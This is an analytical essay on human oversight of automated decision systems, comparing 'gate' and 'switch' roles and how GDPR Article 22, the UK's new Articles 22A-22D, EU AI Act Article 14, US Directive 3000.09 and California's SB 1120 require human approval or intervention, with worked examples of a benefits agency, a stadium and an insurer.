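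A judge deciding on parole may receive a computer's estimate of the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The judge must still make the decision, and can weigh the estimate against the law, the file and the hearing. In Baum and Laux's terms, the judge is a gate who judges beside the system. A surgeon is also a gate, but judges through the system when tissue boundaries are visible only because software projects them into view.

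An early-warning system in intensive care sends alerts without a clinician's approval, but the clinician is on the loop and can override priorities, change the thresholds or call in senior staff. When the system has shaped the clinician's sense of danger, it also influences the clinician's corrections, the part of the arrangement that most depends on independent thought. An operator watching warehouse robots on cameras has the same kind of power to intervene, but can judge their movements with an ordinary understanding of warehouses.

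These are matters of degree, and the parole judge may be less independent than the example assumes. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen, who found that showing people algorithmic risk scores can change their decisions, sometimes making those decisions less accurate or less fair. A judge who sees a "high risk" score before reading the file may interpret the file differently.

Reviewers can also work hard without checking independently. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent's programming. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely, so asking how confident they were would not have helped identify the tasks they had failed.

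The agency can test its officer more directly by mixing known mistakes into the officer's work, 50 with the model's proposal hidden and 50 similar ones with it shown. If the officer finds 40 of the first set and 25 of the second, seeing the proposal probably causes the officer to miss many mistakes. But the test detects only the influence of what is on the screen. An officer who has absorbed the model's habits over several years might find 25 in both sets, so the agency should also give the first set to someone who has never used the system.

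## Meeting laws that require a human

The law may require a benefits agency to use one arrangement even if the agency knows that the other catches more errors. Most of these laws don't use the word "loop", so a designer has to classify them by reading the operative words and asking what the law allows when the human does nothing. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Rule | Operative words | What it asks for | Status |
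|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | "based solely on automated processing" | A gate in practice, or human review on request under some exceptions | In force, with an amendment under negotiation |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | "no meaningful human involvement" | A gate mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, otherwise human review on request | In force since February 5, 2026 |
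| Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act | "disregard, override or reverse the output" | A switch, or a gate with the power to refuse and to stop the system | Applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act | "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" | Two gates | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Neither in general, though its weapon categories separate the two | 2023 text, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
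| California's SB 1120 | "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" | A gate for denials of care on medical grounds | In force since January 1, 2025 |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that stopped courts from assessing people's behavior by automated processing alone. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 covers the agency's suspensions.

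EU data protection authorities read this "right" as a prohibition, which an organization must obey even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Baum and Laux say that the wording naturally reads as requiring a human in the loop. Under the objection rule, if the officer never opens a claimant's file, the claimant loses money through a decision in which no human took part, even though the officer could have objected. The signature rule ensures that a human takes part in every suspension, at least formally.

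Token human involvement is not enough under guidelines adopted in 2017 by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities at the time. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who can only click "Confirm" would fail this test because they cannot change the decision. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018.

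Under the guidelines, an officer's power to refuse may also not be enough if the officer has too little time to review each proposal. If the officer checks 72 of the day's 500 proposals and signs the other 428 unread, those 428 suspensions are probably still solely automated despite the signatures.

A required approval is the safer way to comply, although by the same reasoning a veto might sometimes be enough. An officer who opens a file under the objection rule, reads it properly and decides to leave the suspension in place has arguably taken part in that decision, even though the payment would have stopped anyway. But if the system records only objections, the agency can't distinguish this file from one that nobody opened. It could require the officer to mark each file as reviewed before the suspension goes ahead, but that would turn the veto into a required approval.

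For each suspension, the agency should be able to show who considered it, what information they had and how long they spent. It should also show that officers can refuse without asking anyone, and that they do refuse when the model is wrong. The share of deliberately planted errors that officers catch is better evidence of the latter than their approval rate.

The agency could instead rely on a national law that authorizes automatic suspensions and includes suitable safeguards. Where the exception is a contract or consent, Article 22 itself requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This resembles a power to intervene, but it usually applies after the decision has taken effect, and only if the affected person asks.

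Wilson and colleagues point out that exempting systems with a human role from regulation gives companies an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without being more explicit. Article 22 has this weakness. If an employee's signature takes a decision outside the rule, the person affected also loses the rights that come with the exceptions. A bank customer could then have fewer rights under Article 22 if an employee barely looked at the refusal than if the software had openly made it.

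### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have turned the article into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would have applied the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

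Member states resisted the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (April 2026) confirms that a second draft kept the prohibition. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not itself a rule, keeps the Commission's point that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if other ways of deciding exist.

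The recital would help a bank that employs loan officers but wants software to refuse applications. It would do little for a benefits agency, which normally acts under a statute rather than a contract with the claimant.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament's position is due in February. The Council and Parliament can't begin negotiating before then, so organizations must still follow the existing Article 22.

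### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. An employee's involvement is therefore weak evidence of a human decision if the employee almost always follows a credit score, as in the SCHUFA case.

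The new articles put the word "meaningful" into the law, but they also make it less important whether human involvement is meaningful. Rijo explains that significant automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organization informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. The stricter rule still applies to special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

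Suppose the benefits agency were British. If its model used only wages and addresses, the agency could suspend payments automatically and have the officer handle complaints. If the model used medical records to suspend disability payments, a human would have to be meaningfully involved in each suspension unless an exception such as explicit consent applied.

Review on request helps only the people who ask for it. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal its denials. If the month's 100 wrongly suspended claimants asked for a review at the same rate, even a perfect reviewer would help only about five of them, probably after a missed payment. An organization that relies on this safeguard should therefore make requests easy to submit, count them, and check the quality of the reviews.

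Before the new articles applied, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained in its AI guidance what makes human involvement meaningful. Reviewers must take an active part, weigh and interpret the recommendation, and have the authority and competence to go against it. They should also consider factors beyond the system's output. The regulator's older guidance on automated decisions puts this review before anyone applies the result to the person, so it describes a required approval.

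An organization that meets that standard is in a strong position under the new wording, though the Act lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The organization should therefore record in its compliance file which version of the rules it used.

California's privacy regulator has adopted a similar test for businesses, with duties that apply from January 1, 2027. Human involvement counts if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

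### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system safely.

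The list gives a human powers to intervene, but nothing in it makes the system wait for an approval. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. A system that suspends payments at the end of the day unless the officer objects could therefore comply.

Article 14 doesn't rule out a gate either. An officer who may refuse to sign can disregard the model's output, but refusing proposals one at a time doesn't stop a faulty system from producing them, so the agency would have to add a control that halts the whole process. An officer with only a "Confirm" button can't disregard anything, so that arrangement would not meet Article 14, even though the officer would have to confirm before the agency could stop a payment.

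The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the agency buys software with a good stop control and then gives one officer 500 files a day, the provider may have met its obligations while the agency has not. Article 14 requires powers of oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it need not require that someone be able to veto each emergency stop of a machine that acts in milliseconds. Limits that people set in advance and can revise would make more sense for such a machine.

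A company can't escape these duties just by adding a person. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a human doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if they can't in fact overturn its output.

Parliament approved a postponement of the obligations in June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports, and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Council's adoption to June 29. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* covers the agreement behind it. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions to grant or withdraw public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.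 The agency has a year to prepare for Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to it.

### Two people who must confirm a match

Article 14 clearly requires human approval in one case, remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

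Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system to enforce bans on violent fans, and the system flags a man at the entrance. If either reviewer does nothing, the stadium can't turn him away on the basis of that flag. Both reviewers must therefore approve, whereas either of the two benefits officers could sign alone.

The word "separately" affects how much protection the second person adds. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always copies it, both will still confirm 20%. Requiring two confirmations also blocks more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of these, the stadium loses 19% of them.

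To comply, the stadium should hide each reviewer's answer from the other and set the software to show entrance staff a match only after both reviewers have confirmed it. Getting two signatures on a form after staff have removed someone would be too late. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to some of the most important users.

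### Whether oversight always implies a switch

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a process consciously and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks AI creates. They conclude that oversight always implies being on the loop. As an overseer, a person isn't a necessary link in the decision process and can intervene without taking part in every decision.

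They apply this to the two EU laws. The test in Article 22, as worded, is whether a human was present in the decision, which a perfunctory signature can satisfy, while the test in Article 14 is whether the human was effective. A well-managed power to intervene under Article 14 may therefore protect people better than the required approval that Article 22 seems to demand.

The first conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. A signing officer could have 20 files a day, good training, the full record and complete freedom to refuse. This officer would meet the definition by monitoring the proposals and refusing the wrong ones, which reduces the risk. But payments would still stop only with the officer's signature, so the officer would be a gate for suspensions rather than a switch.

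The argument also needs the premise that oversight is external to the process. Baum and Laux state this premise and say that it holds "by definition", but their formal definition of an overseer doesn't include it. With the premise added, the conclusion follows immediately, but it then depends on a choice about how to use the word "oversight", which a critic need not accept.

EU legislators seem not to have shared it. Article 14 is titled "Human oversight", and its fifth paragraph requires the oversight measures to ensure the two confirmations, so in the stadium the law treats the two required approvers as part of oversight.

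Baum and Laux's best reply is that they are describing roles, not people, and they accept that one person can hold both. The officer supplies a step the process needs by signing, but corrects the process from outside when they notice that the model has misread a whole employer's wages and halt the list. In the stadium, the two reviewers are steps in the decision, while oversight lies with whoever can override or shut down the system. Article 14 even says that the confirmations are required "in addition". Baum and Laux also say that they don't aim to interpret the AI Act's own terms.

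This works well when the officer halts the list, because the model would otherwise have continued making proposals. It works less well for a single refusal. Under the signature rule, the claimant keeps the money whether the officer refuses or does nothing, so a refusal counts as an intervention only if we treat signing as the default. That is plausible for an officer who signs 99% of proposals, but strange for a judge who decides each parole case afresh.

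"Always" is therefore too strong. It is good design to make sure that someone can stop the process as well as approve its individual outputs. But an auditor shouldn't fail a system under Article 14 merely because the person overseeing it must also approve each decision.

The claim that Article 14 may protect people better is more persuasive, though it depends on the facts. The guidance on Article 22 already rejects perfunctory approval, so the two laws are closer in practice than their wording suggests. But an objecting officer with a ranked list, who may catch more errors than a signing officer without one, opens only 100 of the day's 500 files, so 400 people a day lose money without anyone considering their case. Article 14 could permit that if the oversight were effective overall, whereas Article 22 would forbid it unless an exception applied.

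The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so from December 2027 the agency will have to satisfy both. Unless a law authorizes automatic suspensions, the agency would need enough officers to consider every file, and they would need the power to refuse a proposal and stop the system.

### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives four conditions that help an auditor check whether a person can oversee a system "effectively". The overseer needs the causal power to affect the system and epistemic access, meaning relevant knowledge of the situation. They also need self-control, which is the ability to act on their own judgment and can be undermined by exhaustion or distraction. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do what the role is for. The table lists each condition with the closest requirement in the AI Act.

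| Condition | Closest requirement in the AI Act | Evidence at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Power to override the output and stop the system | Test cases in which an objection saved the payment and a stop halted the list |
| Epistemic access | Ability to understand the system and interpret its output | The officer sees the full record and can explain where the model tends to fail |
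| Self-control | Awareness of over-reliance, and support from the deployer | Limits on workload, and similar catch rates early and late in the day |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | Targets that don't reward officers for clearing the list quickly |

The last row is easy to neglect because software can't provide what it describes. A trained officer with full information and a working stop control may still let doubtful suspensions through if each objection counts against their bonus. The agency can check the bonus scheme for this problem, even though it can't inspect anyone's intentions.

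Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, offer a broader framework in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2026). Baum and Laux cite it to support the point that someone in the right causal position also needs the capacities, information and authority to use it effectively. They also cite it on the harder problem of deciding how much risk reduction is enough. Effectiveness depends on technical, individual and contextual factors together, and there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

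None of the rules in this section sets a minimum catch rate, so an agency that measures 47% can't look up whether that is high enough. It can still show that it knows the figure, has compared it with realistic alternatives, and has fixed the largest source of missed errors. Without the measurement, it could show only that it had assigned someone to watch.

AI agents make these laws harder to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a person can't approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task, and that monitoring an agent requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. The first claim goes too far, since some coding agents do ask before each action. The second is important for Article 14, because a stop button does little to serve the law's purpose if the person overseeing the agent can't tell when to press it.

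### Weapons under Directive 3000.09

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. In the United States, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version of the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in department policy. People often assume that the directive does require one. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By itself, that wording requires neither human approval before the system acts nor a power to intervene.

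More specifically, the definitions describe a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It should not attack without that selection, so the operator's approval is required for the choice of target. A homing missile can qualify even if nobody has the power to call it back after launch.

Once someone activates an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further approval, though an operator can intervene and end the attack. A manufacturer could count the activation as a required human approval if it defined the process broadly enough, but for a person in the weapon's path, the relevant process begins after activation.

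The directive also allows autonomous weapons without this kind of supervision. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field. Their approval doesn't require a human to be involved in any particular attack.

A developer who calls a weapon semi-autonomous should be able to show that it can't engage a target nobody selected, even when communications fail. For an operator-supervised weapon, the evidence should include how long operators take to notice a mistake and stop the attack, because the directive's definition requires that they can do so "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

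CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was September 3, so anyone relying on the 2023 definitions should check whether a later version has replaced them.

Just Security argues that the definitions need tightening but not a complete overhaul, and that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous with operator-supervised systems. CSIS wants a larger change that would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The system would then include earlier steps, such as software selecting people or vehicles as possible targets. An operator who must approve each strike might have no part in those steps.

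### California's rule on denying care

Of these rules, California's SB 1120 most clearly requires human approval. Under the law, an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

The law also requires the clinician to review and consider the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. A signature alone isn't enough, so doctors who signed denials in batches without opening patient files, as former Cigna employees described, would not meet this standard.

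To show compliance, an insurer could produce records of which clinician decided each case, the clinician's qualifications and the documents they opened. It should also show that its software can't send a denial before the clinician has entered a decision.

The ban on software decisions doesn't mention approvals, so it seems to let software approve requests without a human. On that reading, an insurer can have software quickly approve a routine scan and send doubtful requests to a clinician. But the next sentence of the law is broader and reserves any determination of medical necessity for clinicians. A cautious insurer would therefore limit automatic approval to requests that don't raise a medical question, or get legal advice before going further.

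The word "delay" addresses harm to patients whose requests nobody has denied. An insurer could satisfy the ban on automated denials and still harm patients by leaving doubtful requests, such as those for surgery, in a long queue for a clinician's review. The benefits agency doesn't have this problem, because the claimant keeps the money until an officer signs the suspension.

If its contracts and legal advice allow it, an insurer could automatically approve requests that nobody answers in time. Every denial would then require a clinician, and a slow review would cost the insurer money rather than deprive the patient of treatment.
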